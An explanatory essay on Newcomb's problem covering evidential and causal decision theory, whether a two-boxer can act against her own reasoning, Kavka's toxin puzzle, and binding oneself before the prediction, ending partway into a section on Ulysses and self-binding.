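# Acting irrationally to beat a predictor, and binding oneself, in Newcomb's problem

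## Newcomb's problem and the wish to beat the predictor

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle about rational choice. A person faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and she keeps whatever is in the boxes she takes. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast her choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that she would take both.

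William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the puzzle. The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to his colleagues in 1969 in "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", and he returned to it in 1974 and 1993, as Schmidtz and Wright note in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008). Most people readily accept both of the principles in his title. Under the expected utility principle, you should pick the act with the best expected result. Under the dominance principle, you should pick one act over another if it does better whatever the state of the world. In Newcomb's problem, the two principles lead to different choices.

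Many people who study Newcomb's problem conclude that taking both boxes is the only rational choice. But they see that the million goes to people who they think reason badly. Some of them therefore ask whether they should leave the thousand behind even if that is irrational, find a way to make themselves leave it, or try to fool the predictor. Whether any of this could work depends on the order of events and on what the predictor can know.

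### The order of events

Nozick asked his readers to imagine having enormous confidence in the predictions of a being, perhaps from another planet with more advanced science. In the passage, which Wedgwood quotes in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, the being has often predicted your choices correctly and has never, to your knowledge, got one wrong. It has also often been right about other people in this same situation. *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* retells the problem with a being called Omega, which has been right in all 100 observed cases.

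The puzzle does not need an alien, though. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, sets it in a facility that someone with ample funds and flexible ethics could actually build, where the predictor relies on ordinary statistical differences in how various sorts of people choose. He also spells out the sequence more fully than most writers do:

1. The participant enters an examination room. The predictor examines her, and may know things about her history as well.
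2. The predictor makes its prediction and fills the opaque box or leaves it empty. Nobody can change the contents after that.
3. The participant goes to a second room, with paper, pencil and as much time as she likes, and thinks about what to do.
4. She takes one box or both and leaves with the money.

The third step has to come after the second. If the participant did all her thinking before the predictor filled the boxes, her thoughts could influence the prediction, and she would have an ordinary causal reason to think one-boxing thoughts. Neal allows that she may have thought about the problem before she arrived, but she remains free to reconsider and reach a different conclusion.

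He also stipulates that the predictor is part of the physical world and cannot look into the future. It is right with a fixed probability, R, which is the same for people who take one box and people who take two. If R = 0.9, about ninety of every hundred one-boxers find the million, and about ninety of every hundred two-boxers find the opaque box empty. The participant knows all this, cares only about the money, and plays only once, so she has no reason to build a reputation.

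She must also have no private reason to think the predictor is better or worse at predicting her than at predicting anyone else. Neal shows why with a story from Viger, Hefer and Viger, in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes. So she can work out, before deciding anything, that the opaque box is empty, and she no longer faces Newcomb's problem.

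The game can end in four ways:

| The predictor expected | The participant takes | She receives | The prediction was |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | $1,000,000 | right |
| One box | Both boxes | $1,001,000 | wrong |
| Both boxes | One box | $0 | wrong |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | $1,000 | right |

### The case for one box and the case for two

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that one should choose the act that gives the best expectation on learning that one has done it. Learning that you have taken one box is good news, because it means the predictor probably saw it coming. At R = 0.9 the sums are:

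- One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

If the predictor's accuracy is R, the expected value of taking one box is R × $1,000,000, and that of taking both is $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. The first is larger whenever R is above 0.5005, so EDT favours taking one box even if the predictor is barely better than a coin toss. The threshold depends on the ratio between the prizes, but not strongly. Neal calculates that if the large prize were only ten times the small one, EDT would still favour one box at any accuracy above 0.55.

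Nozick thought that opinions would divide only over a nearly infallible predictor. He presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6, everyone would take both boxes. Neal thinks Nozick was wrong about what people would do, and points out that recent writers often discuss the problem with a predictor who is right 90% of the time. The arithmetic partly supports Neal. At an accuracy of 0.6, the expected value under EDT is still $600,000 for one box and $401,000 for both, so anyone who takes only one box with a more accurate predictor because of the EDT calculation ought to do the same at 0.6.

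Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that one should choose the act whose effects are best in expectation. Nothing the participant does in the second room has any effect on what is in the opaque box. So, as Wedgwood explains, she should not use one probability of the million for one-boxing and another for two-boxing, as EDT does. She should use a single probability, p, for a fact that is out of her hands:

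- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which comes to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

R affects these formulas only through p. Suppose again that R = 0.9, and that a participant gives herself even odds of one-boxing. She should then put p at 0.5, which makes one box worth $500,000 and both boxes $501,000. If she thinks she has only a one in ten chance of one-boxing, p drops to 0.18, and the figures become $180,000 and $181,000. Her prospects are much worse in the second case, but taking both boxes is still worth exactly $1,000 more than taking one.

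Because taking both boxes always brings $1,000 more than taking one, she can argue from dominance without using probabilities. If the predictor expected her to take one box, taking both brings $1,001,000 and taking one brings $1,000,000. If it expected her to take both, taking both brings $1,000 and taking one brings nothing.

Arguments of this form sometimes fail. A student who reasons that she will either pass or fail, and that skipping revision saves her an evening in either case, is mistaken, because revising affects whether she passes. Two-boxers argue that the choice has no such influence in Newcomb's problem. Wedgwood rejects CDT as a general theory but thinks it gets this case right, and he finds it simply foolish to turn down the extra money.

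The philosopher David Lewis, another two-boxer, traced the disagreement in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* to two kinds of "if" sentence. One-boxers find the indicative kind convincing: if I take one box I will be a millionaire, and if I take both I will not. Two-boxers find the counterfactual kind convincing: if I took only one box, I would be a thousand dollars poorer than I will be after taking both, though a person facing the boxes can accept both sentences.

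Grammar probably can't settle which kind of counterfactual should guide a choice. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of a man obsessive about his eight hours' sleep, who can truly say that if he had got up at six rather than eight, he would have gone to bed at ten rather than midnight. That counterfactual runs backwards in time, from a later event to an earlier one, and on a similar reading "if I took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it" is also true. The paper does not press the point. It grants that Gibbard and Harper (1978), who gave an early statement of CDT in terms of counterfactuals in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, may simply stipulate a reading that does not run backwards. The dispute then moves from what the sentences mean to which of them a rational person should act on.

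Philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem, and two-boxing is the most common view but not a majority one. Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers from around the world for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 39.0% of those who answered the Newcomb question accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.2% accepted or leaned towards one, and 30.8% gave some other answer (the total passes 100% because respondents could endorse more than one option). Only 1,071 people answered the question, while the other 714, or 40%, skipped it or did not know the problem well enough.

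### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Lewis's title, "Why Ain'cha Rich?", is what one-boxers ask two-boxers who think they are so smart. If the predictor is right nine times in ten, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. A rule of choice that reliably leaves its followers with less money seems unlikely to be the rational one.

Lewis endorsed Gibbard and Harper's reply that if somebody is very good at predicting behaviour and pays well for predicted irrationality, irrational people will end up richer than rational ones. On this view, the two-boxer's poverty is not evidence that she made a mistake. She never had a choice between a million and a thousand, because by the time she chose there was no million for her to take. Lewis changed one word, calling the irrational "pre-rewarded" because the money was in place before they acted and their act did not bring it about. Philosophers still dispute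 whether this answer is adequate, or whether a rational agent must by definition be one who ends up rich.

Lewis then asked whether one-boxers must also accept Gibbard and Harper's moral that a good enough predictor could enrich irrational people. The moral sounds like a truism, whatever rationality turns out to be, but Lewis concluded, with regret, that one-boxers can consistently deny it.

His argument imagines that the predictor changes sides. Until now it has left the million for people it expected to make the choice that is irrational by CDT. From now on, it announces, it will leave the million only for people it expects to make the choice that is irrational by EDT, whichever that is, and if neither choice is irrational by EDT it will never leave a million. Everybody believes the announcement. The trouble is that no such policy can exist. By EDT, one-boxing is the better choice exactly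 when it raises the probability of the million by more than one in a thousand, since the million is a thousand times the sum left behind. That gives three cases:

- Suppose one-boxing raises the probability by less than a thousandth. Then one-boxing is irrational by EDT, so the predictor pays the people it expects to one-box. But in that case one-boxing is excellent evidence of the million, and raises its probability almost to certainty.
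- Suppose it raises the probability by more than a thousandth. Then two-boxing is the irrational choice, the predictor pays expected two-boxers, and one-boxing is evidence that the million is *not* there.
- Suppose it raises the probability by exactly a thousandth. Then neither choice is irrational, the predictor never pays, and one-boxing does not raise the probability at all.

Each supposition contradicts itself. Some people who heard the argument objected that a participant might already be certain of doing whatever EDT recommends, and so give up on the million from the start and take both boxes. Lewis answered that someone who is certain what he will do has stopped deliberating.

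This result explains why only someone who thinks two-boxing is rational can sensibly wonder whether to act irrationally in Newcomb's problem. For a follower of EDT, good reason to expect that a choice will go with a fortune is enough to make that choice rational. She may be unlucky and end up poor, but she cannot expect the irrational choice to be the lucrative one. She thinks the irrational choice is taking both boxes, which she expects to yield $101,000, compared with $900,000 for taking one. Someone who thinks two-boxing is rational, however, believes that rich people make the choice she rejects.

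In the transparent version of the problem, followers of EDT share her predicament. Both boxes are open, so the participant sees whether the million is there before she chooses. As before, the predictor has put the million in its box only if it expected her to take that box alone. Neal reports that defenders of EDT and CDT alike widely regard two-boxing as rational here, because taking one box can tell her nothing new about contents she already sees. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* observes that agents who follow either theory end up poor. A follower of EDT who sees an empty box has nothing to gain by taking it alone, but she can still wish that the predictor had expected her to. Neal has reservations about this version because a participant who sees the contents can react to them, which gives the prediction a causal effect on the choice that it doesn't have in the standard problem.

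### Two meanings of "beating" the predictor

By the two-boxer's own calculation, acting irrationally by leaving the thousand behind once the contents of the boxes are fixed makes her exactly $1,000 worse off. The reward that Gibbard and Harper describe goes to *predicted* irrationality, and the prediction is made before she chooses. She envies the rich one-boxer for that earlier prediction.

People who say they want to beat the predictor may want to win the million, or they may want to make the prediction false. The payoff table shows that a person can achieve the first aim without the second. Someone who takes only one box and finds a million in it has won the money, but she has also done exactly what the predictor expected.

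If she makes the prediction false, she ends up in one of the two remaining rows, which are the best and worst outcomes in the game. If the predictor expected her to take one box and she takes both, she gets $1,001,000. If it expected her to take both and she takes one, she gets nothing. The payoff from fooling the predictor therefore depends on which choice she makes. At R = 0.9, about one in ten two-boxers fools it and gets the top prize, while about one in ten one-boxers fools it and gets nothing.

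The sums at stake are also lopsided. With her choice held fixed, a change in the prediction is worth a million dollars to her, while a change in her choice is worth only $1,000 with the prediction held fixed. She therefore gains $1,000 by falsifying a prediction of one-boxing and loses $1,000 by falsifying a prediction of two-boxing, so even someone who could defy the predictor at will would gain at most $1,000 from the defiance itself. The million dollars goes to anyone the predictor expects to take one box, whether or not she then does so.

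So there are three different things that a would-be winner might propose to do, and they belong to different moments in the story.

In the second room, she might work out that two-boxing is rational and still believe it, but take only one box. She would do this in the hope that the predictor foresaw it. The contents of the boxes are already fixed, so the proposal depends on her being the sort of person who can do this and on the predictor having noticed.

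She might instead **bind herself**, which means doing something now that fixes her later act, so that she makes no new decision then. If she does this before the predictor examines her, she can influence the prediction causally, so a follower of CDT can approve. It is much less clear what she could gain by binding herself if she thinks of it only after the examination.

Or she might try to **do the unexpected**, by working out what the predictor foresees and doing the opposite, or by letting a coin decide. A false prediction benefits her only if the predictor expected her to take one box. Nozick guarded against the coin toss from the start by stipulating that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees that she will leave her choice to chance.

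## Whether one can choose against one's own reasoning

A participant may think that two-boxing is rational but wonder whether to take one box anyway. One reply is that she can't, because choosing is the last step of reasoning about what to do. She has concluded that she should take both boxes, and on this view she has no separate power of choice that would let her take only one.

### The inability objection

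The reply has five steps:

1. When a person makes a deliberate choice, it follows her overall judgement about which act is best.
2. Once the predictor has filled the boxes, the two-boxer judges that taking both is best.
3. So she cannot choose to take only one.
4. An act that a person cannot choose is not an option for her, and it is never true that she ought to do something that is not an option.
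5. So it is not true that the two-boxer ought to take one box, and there is no point in advising her to.

Step 2 is hard to dispute because it only describes her. If she remembers the one-boxers' arguments once she is in the second room and they convince her, she will take one box, but she will be following her judgement, not defying it. Neal's stipulation that she cares only about the money also matters. Without it, she might think that two boxes pay better and still judge one box best overall, perhaps because she would be ashamed to look greedy. The objection is about someone who wants only money, is convinced that both boxes will bring her more of it, and stays convinced.

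### Weakness of will

Most people can remember doing something while thinking that they ought to be doing something else. Philosophers call this weakness of will. If it really happens, choice does not always follow judgement, and step 1 is false as it stands.

The classic modern treatment of acting against one's own judgement is Donald Davidson's *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970). It describes a man who has just settled into bed when he remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He reflects that his teeth are strong and that getting up may spoil his sleep, and concludes that, everything considered, he would do better to stay in bed. Then he gets up and brushes them. Since brushing one's teeth is not a temptation, the example shows that people can act against their judgement even when they aren't tempted to.

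Davidson saw that two attractive principles seem to make this impossible. The first is that someone who judges one act better than another wants more to do it. The second is that someone who wants more to do one act, and believes herself free to do either, will do that one if she does either intentionally. To explain how the man in bed is possible, Davidson distinguished two judgements. The man's conclusion that staying in bed is better in light of everything he has considered is a judgement about what the reasons support. The judgement that goes with acting is the unconditional one that this act is better. A person can reach the conclusion about the reasons and fail to make the unconditional judgement that fits it. He is then irrational, but he doesn't contradict himself, and he acts intentionally.

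On Davidson's account, a two-boxer could work out that she has more reason to take both boxes, accept that conclusion, and still take one box on purpose. A version of step 1 remains true, because her choice would match her unconditional judgement. But that version is too weak to support the objection, because her reasoning about the boxes no longer guarantees which unconditional judgement she will make.

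Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, thinks that people can even knowingly do things they believe have no justification at all. He separates normative reasons, which justify an act, from motivating reasons, which explain why the person did it. When people ask why somebody committed a terrible crime, they want to know the motive, and learning it does not make them think any better of the crime. A two-boxer could easily have such a motive for taking one box. She wants a million dollars, and she can't stop thinking that the people who get it are the ones who leave the thousand. She thinks this is a bad reason, but it would explain why she took one box.

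However, weakness of will is not much use as a strategy, because people don't choose it. A participant who sets out to be weak-willed because she expects to get more money that way has judged one-boxing best after all. The lapse itself doesn't earn her anything either. If she finds a million, it is because the predictor had already noticed that she was prone to such lapses.

### Being unable and being sure not to

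Taking one box requires no skill or strength, and nobody is stopping the participant from doing it. The "cannot" in step 3 therefore has to come from her rationality. Perhaps a rational person is unable to do what she knows is worse.

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), the philosopher David Gauthier argues that being rational does not limit what a person can do in the way that her capacities and character traits may. He adapts a story from Hume about two farmers. My crops will be ready next week and yours a week later, and we would both gain by harvesting together. But I am retiring to Florida after the harvest, I don't care about you, and once you have helped me I gain nothing by helping you. You know this, so you don't help me, and we each harvest alone. Someone might say that harvesting alone is the best I can do *given that I am rational*, much as a person with a bad back does the best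 she can. Gauthier disagrees, because a rational person has many possible acts and chooses among them by her reasons. An act is possible for her if she would do it, or at least might, if she had sufficient reason to.

The two-boxer passes this test. If a stranger offered her $5,000 to leave the thousand behind, she would easily take just one box. In Newcomb's problem, she lacks a reason to do so that she accepts. It may be certain that she will take both boxes, but she could still take one, just as an honest cashier who is certain not to rob the till could still rob it.

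Gauthier's test is probably too generous in some cases. A man with a severe phobia of spiders would pick one up if he chose to, but he can't bring himself to choose it, so he seems unable to do it. His fear persists even when somebody offers him good money, whereas the two-boxer's reluctance to take only one box disappears as soon as she is offered more than $1,000 to do so. Her choice responds to reasons, which is more or less what people mean by being in control of what one does.

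### What counts as an option

The objection also assumes that an act is not one of a person's options if she cannot choose it (step 4). This is somewhat plausible, since nobody ought to do the impossible, but it becomes a problem when "cannot" covers everything that her own reasoning will stop her from doing.

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed a related case in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and the best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it, which would be worse than declining and letting somebody else do it. Jackson and Pargetter think he ought to decline, because of what would happen if he accepted. Their opponents think he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course open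 to him. Both sides agree that he *could* write the review. If his certain failure meant that he could not, accepting and writing would not be a course open to him, and this disagreement would not arise.

The professor's difficulty arises because his plan has two parts, and he has to choose the first while expecting not to carry out the second. A participant facing two boxes has only one choice to make, so the dispute about Procrastinate does not affect her. It would affect someone who planned a day ahead to take one box but expected to change her mind.

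In *Options and the Subjective Ought*, Brian Hedden (2012) defines a person's options more narrowly, as the decisions she is able to make at a given time. On this definition, writing the review next month is not one of the professor's options today, though deciding to write it may be. The definition fits the second room well, but it does not settle whether the two-boxer is able to decide on one box, because that depends on what ability requires.

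If people could choose only what their own reasoning supported, then by the same five steps a convinced one-boxer could not take both boxes, because she judges one box best. Taking both would not be an option for her, so it would not be true that she ought to do it. Two-boxers say that she ought to, and that she is throwing away $1,000, but they can't say this if they also accept the inability objection. The dominance argument would also be pointless, because it compares two acts and each participant would have only one available.

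### Whether accurate prediction leaves anything to choose

A more sweeping argument, made in online debate in 2025, holds that no participant in Newcomb's problem has a free choice, whatever she thinks is rational. On this view, if somebody can predict her act at better than chance, however hard she tries to avoid being predicted, that act is not free. Asking what she should choose is like asking what a circuit should output when its wiring already determines the output.

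The argument draws on two examples about getting out of bed. If I correctly predict that you will get up tomorrow, I haven't shown that you were unfree, because you weren't trying to prove me wrong. But suppose I bet you $100,000 that I can predict, a day ahead, which side of the bed you will get out of each morning for a month, and I am right more than three times in four. You had a strong reason to be unpredictable and you failed, so you weren't choosing freely. The argument concludes that a participant in Newcomb's problem should take both boxes if she is free, since she can trick the predictor, but that if she isn't free, she has nothing to decide and can only hope that she turns out to be a one-boxer.

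Many philosophers are compatibilists, who think an act can be free even if earlier causes determine it. For a compatibilist, an act is free when it comes from the person's own deliberation and would have been different if she had judged differently. A predictor who studies her does not interfere with that deliberation. Anyone can know in advance that a calculator will show 83 for 71 + 12, but the calculator still has to do the addition, and the forecast is right only because of how the addition comes out. Similarly, the forecast of a participant's choice depends on how she thinks, and she still has to do the thinking. Defenders of the 2025 argument answer that nobody advises a calculator about what to display. That is true, but people, unlike calculators, sometimes change their minds when they hear a good argument, so advice is one of the things that determine what they do.

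The argument also seems to fail on its own terms. In its example of the ordinary morning, a correct prediction leaves you free if you weren't trying to falsify it. The participant in Newcomb's problem is trying to get money, not to be unpredictable, and a correctly predicted two-boxer may never have considered surprising the predictor. Even the man who loses the bet has only shown that he is bad at being random, since on any particular morning he could have put his feet down on the other side.

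### Where the objection matters

The two-boxer doesn't need the inability objection at the moment of choice. If she can take only one box, CDT implies that she shouldn't, because she would get $1,000 less than by taking both. If she can't, she has no decision to make about whether to do it.

A day earlier, if the predictor has not yet examined her, CDT gives her an excellent reason to become someone the predictor will expect to take one box. The easiest way would be to form a sincere intention to take one box the next day. But she knows that when the next day comes, she will see no reason to carry it out.

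Gauthier concedes that the irrationality of an act can make a different, earlier act impossible, though it does not make the irrational act itself impossible. Suppose I could get my neighbour's help by sincerely assuring him that I will help with his harvest in return. An insincere assurance would fail, because he is a good judge of sincerity and I am a poor liar. To give a sincere one, I must intend to help and believe that I will. I can't give one if I think that helping him will be irrational and that I will be rational when the time comes, even though I am able to help him.

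### Kavka's toxin puzzle

The philosopher Gregory Kavka isolated this difficulty in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), a paper that grew out of his work on nuclear deterrence. In it, an eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He offers you a million dollars if a reliable brain scanner finds, at midnight, that you intend to drink it the following afternoon. You don't have to drink the toxin to be paid. The money will reach your account in the morning, hours before you are due to drink, and you are free to change your mind once you have it.

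You would gladly accept a day's illness for a million dollars, and you don't even have to be ill to get it. But if at midnight you still plan to take the money and leave the vial alone, you don't intend to drink. You also can't form the intention tonight while planning to change your mind afterwards, because if you plan to change your mind, you don't have the intention and, as Kavka remarks, at most intend to intend.

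Your son, a strategist at the Pentagon, suggests giving yourself a separate reason to drink. You could sign away all your assets to your least favourite political party, or hire a hitman to kill you, if you don't drink. Your daughter, a lawyer, has read the contract and finds that it forbids such incentives, as well as using hypnotists or making yourself forget the relevant facts. You remember Newcomb's problem and look for evidence that earlier winners were the ones who drank. Your nephew, a private investigator, reports that you are the first person to get the offer. In an alternative Kavka mentions, he reports that past winners drank less often than past losers. As midnight approaches, you grit your teeth and mutter "I will drink that toxin" over and over.

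Kavka concludes that you can't form the intention to drink the toxin, or can do so only with extreme difficulty. He thinks that intentions are dispositions to act, which people base on their reasons for acting. The million dollars gives you a reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink, so you have no basis for the intention. If intentions were instead commands that people give themselves, you could simply issue one at midnight. He compares intention with belief. A large reward for believing something false would not enable you to believe it, because evidence constrains belief, much as reasons for acting constrain intention.

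Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out the argument in numbered steps, two of which are central. The first is that you will have no good reason to drink the toxin, since drinking it cannot affect whether you have the money. The second is that nobody can intend to do something if she rightly believes she will have no good reason to do it and a substantial reason not to.

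### Why the intention is hard to form

Rudy-Hiller thinks a reason to intend something doesn't always have to be a reason to do it, so the billionaire's offer can't be dismissed as the wrong sort of reason on that ground. For example, people sometimes settle a question early so that they can put it out of their minds and get on with other work. They are responding to a benefit of having the intention, which they get whatever they later do.

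Rudy-Hiller attributes to Kavka the more modest suggestion that you can't intend an act if you believe that you will have no justification for it when the time comes. Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, also starts from the gap between having an excellent reason to intend an act and having no reason to do it, but he challenges the suggestion with a character named Ted. Ted is cursed to drink every vial of toxin he comes across, and he controls only whether he does so intentionally. His intentions also persist unless he finds a sufficient reason to drop them. Since he will be ill tomorrow in any case, he has no reason to drop an intention to drink, so he can form it tonight and win the million, even though he still has no justification for drinking. Mele concludes that other people can't form the intention because they are sure that when the time comes they will not even try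 to drink.

Rudy-Hiller explains that belief by the lack of a motive. On his view, you can't intend an act if you believe you will have no motivating reason that could explain your doing it on purpose. Ted will have such a reason, though an unusual one, because he will intend to drink and have no reason to abandon that intention. Ordinary people know that nothing would move them to pick up the vial tomorrow afternoon.

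Rudy-Hiller's principle applies differently to a two-boxer who plans to take one box. She can expect the million to tempt her when she faces the boxes, and that temptation could explain why she leaves the thousand. If an intention requires only a motive, she can intend to take one box while thinking it irrational. Mele's condition is harder for her to meet. If she is certain that she will follow her calculations tomorrow, she cannot intend to ignore them, whatever she expects to feel. A person who knows that she often acts against her better judgement is less certain, and may be able to form the intention.

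### Gauthier's answer and Bratman's

Everyone would like to intend at midnight to drink, and then not drink the next day. Gauthier accepts that nobody can plan this, though a person could sincerely intend to drink and then not do it. She can only plan to intend and drink, which leaves her ill and rich, or to do neither, which leaves her as she was. Since being ill and rich is better, Gauthier concludes that it is rational both to form the intention and to drink.

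He argues that you should keep such a commitment if keeping it makes your life go better than it would have gone had you never made it. Otherwise, the commitment was foolish and you may drop it. The drinker with a million in the bank is far better off than if she had never formed the intention, so she should drink. If the money never arrived, she need not drink.

Gauthier defends this with another story. Suppose the billionaire would accept it as proof of intention if you spent the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a time lock set to release the toxin in the morning. The million dollars would surely be worth such a night. Gauthier argues that it must then be rational simply to make up your mind to drink, which gets you the same money without the bad night. His opponent can agree that making up your mind would be better *if you could do it*, and still think that drinking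 is pointless by the time you have to do it. Unlike the person on the couch, someone who has only made up her mind still has to decide in the morning whether to drink.

Levy argues that Gauthier's answer needs the rationality of the intention to pass to the act. Forming the intention is rational because it brings in a million dollars, but drinking brings in nothing. Someone might reply that you have promised yourself to drink. Levy answers that you made the promise to serve your own interests, and leaving the vial alone now serves them better. He thinks Gauthier has not ruled out the possibility that it is rational to form the intention and irrational to carry it out.

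Michael Bratman thinks that drinking the toxin is not rational. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, he points out that reconsidering a plan takes time and can upset other plans that depend on it. It can therefore be reasonable to carry out a plan after circumstances change, even if you would have dropped it had you stopped to think. But this does little to justify drinking the toxin, since a minute's thought would spare the drinker a day of pain.

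Bratman analyzes the toxin case using his linking principle, which Holton (2009) quotes and explains in *Strength of Will*. Roughly, you should not form an intention now if you believe that, when the time comes, you ought rationally to abandon it. Bratman adds that whether it is rational to stick to a plan depends on whether you would be glad at the end if you stuck to it and regret it if you didn't. Someone who has resolved not to smoke tonight may well meet this condition, even if she would rather smoke when offered a cigarette. The toxin drinker doesn't meet it. If she drinks, she ends the day ill and has gained nothing by it, and if she doesn't, she ends it healthy with a million dollars and nothing to regret. So she ought to abandon the intention when the time comes, and by the linking principle she should not form it.

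Gauthier and Bratman disagree about which comparison should guide the choice tomorrow afternoon. Gauthier compares drinking with never having made the commitment, and Bratman compares it with not drinking. Bratman's comparison is more natural for somebody holding the vial, because she can no longer choose never to have made the commitment. Holton has a related worry about the view that a person should simply follow the ranking she had when she made her resolution. He thinks it makes too little of her agency at the time of action, as if she were a machine locked into a plan. Gauthier's view is less rigid, since it lets her drop a foolish commitment, but the worry still applies to a person who can see that drinking will do nothing for her. In Gauthier's favor, his drinker gets the million, whereas if Bratman is right, a rational person who knows what she will do tomorrow gets nothing.

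Bratman's conclusion is also limited, because the linking principle concerns only which intentions are *rational* to form. It does not imply that an irrational intention is impossible, and someone asking whether to be irrational on purpose may not mind violating the principle. She would still have to meet Mele's condition or Rudy-Hiller's.

### How far the toxin puzzle resembles Newcomb's problem

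Goldstein's *Examining boxing and toxin* (2003) describes the players in Newcomb's problem and the toxin puzzle as tormented. The Newcomb player wants to have a one-boxer's temperament when the predictor looks at her, and then an unplanned change of temperament when she chooses. The toxin player tries to hold on to an intention until midnight, knowing that she doesn't have to act on it to win. Goldstein thinks the two puzzles share a structure with the surprise examination, in which a teacher tells pupils they will have a test on a day when they don't expect it.

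| | Toxin puzzle | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| What earns the million | Intending to drink, at midnight | The predictor's expecting her to take one box |
| Cost of the later act | A day of illness | $1,000 |
| Effect of the later act on the million | None | None |
| What she knows when she acts | Whether she has the million | Not whether the opaque box is full |

In Kavka's toxin puzzle, the billionaire pays you if, at midnight, you intend to drink the toxin the next afternoon, and you keep the money even if you change your mind at breakfast. The predictor in Newcomb's problem fills the opaque box according to the act it expects, so a participant who sincerely intends to take only that box will find it empty if the predictor expects her to abandon her intention. Nor does she need an intention, since the predictor may expect someone who has never heard of the problem to take only the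 opaque box, and so put the million in it.

The two cases also differ in what a person can learn from the later act. When the time comes to drink, you have already looked at your bank balance, so drinking can't be further evidence that you have the money. EDT, which favours taking one box in the standard Newcomb's problem, therefore gives you no reason to drink. In this respect the toxin puzzle is closer to the transparent version, where the participant can see the million before she chooses. The report on earlier winners from Kavka's nephew removes any hope of finding such evidence beforehand.

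The toxin puzzle shows how hard it can be to intend an act you expect to have no reason to do, but it does not show that a participant facing the boxes cannot take only one. Someone who hears about the predictor a day early may find it hard to form the intention to take one box, and the intention may not be enough, because she needs to be someone who will still take one box tomorrow. But she has an advantage over Kavka's reader, because the billionaire's contract forbids hitmen, legal agreements and hypnotists, while the usual rules of Newcomb's problem do not forbid them.

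## Binding oneself before the prediction is made

Suppose a participant hears about the game on Monday, and the predictor will examine her and fill the boxes on Tuesday. She follows CDT and knows that once she is in the second room she will want both boxes. On Monday, though, the opaque box has not been filled yet, and she can still affect what goes into it. If she commits herself to one-boxing and the examination reveals this, the predictor will put in the million because of what she did. CDT chooses acts for their effects, so this gives her a reason to commit. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, calls it uncontroversial that anyone who can commit herself to one-boxing at this stage should do so.

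### What early binding is worth

At R = 0.9, she can expect $900,000 if she is bound to take one box and $101,000 if she isn't, since she will then take both. EDT gives the same figures for taking one box and taking both in the second room, but on Monday a follower of CDT can accept them too, because binding is then a cause of the million as well as evidence for it. Binding is therefore worth up to $799,000 to her, and she should pay any smaller amount for it.

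Binding raises the probability that the predictor expects one box from 0.1 to 0.9. This adds $800,000 to her expected winnings, and subtracting the $1,000 she gives up in the other box leaves the $799,000. At accuracy R, binding is worth (2R − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000, which is $199,000 at R = 0.6 and zero at R = 0.5005. A binding that the predictor usually overlooks is still worth having if it raises the probability of the million by more than 0.001.

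The sums are correct only if the predictor forecasts a bound agent's choice exactly as accurately as an unbound agent's. It might forecast a bound agent's choice more accurately, because a signed contract is easier to interpret than a state of mind. If the predictor is certain to notice the contract, she is sure of $1,000,000 and binding is worth $899,000. But the predictor might instead rely on her old school records and miss the contract. It would then forecast the same choice whatever she signs on Monday, and binding would just lose her $1,000.

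She would do best if she seemed to be bound but had a secret way out, because she could then collect $1,001,000. But the way out is worth only $1,000 to her. If it lowers the probability that the predictor expects her to take one box by more than 0.001, she is better off without it.

A follower of EDT takes one box in the standard problem, so she has no need to bind herself. In the transparent version, she would take both boxes once she could see inside them, so binding herself beforehand would help. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, points out that she will bind herself if she can do so before she sees the boxes, and that she will end up rich.

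All this assumes the participant knows which game is coming. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn has suggested that people should bind themselves to one-boxing even if they have no reason to expect a predictor. Schwarz objects with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same, but a demon has worked out what you would do in Newcomb's problem and has put a million in the opaque box only if you would take *both* boxes there. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge, so people who have bound themselves to one-box in Newcomb's problem leave with $1,000, while people who would two-box there leave with $1,001,000. Schwarz thinks neither demon is more far-fetched than the other, so without more information nobody can tell which disposition would earn more. A reader replied that many people in ordinary life reward those they judge trustworthy, while demons who punish trustworthiness are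 rare. This seems right about trust, but Schwarz answered that people in those everyday situations also care about integrity and reputation, and so may not be facing Newcomb's problem. A participant who has been told the rules on Monday doesn't need to settle this question.

### Removing the option

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and orders them to tie him to the mast, and to tighten the ropes if he begs to be released. The social theorist Jon Elster made the story a standard example of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979).

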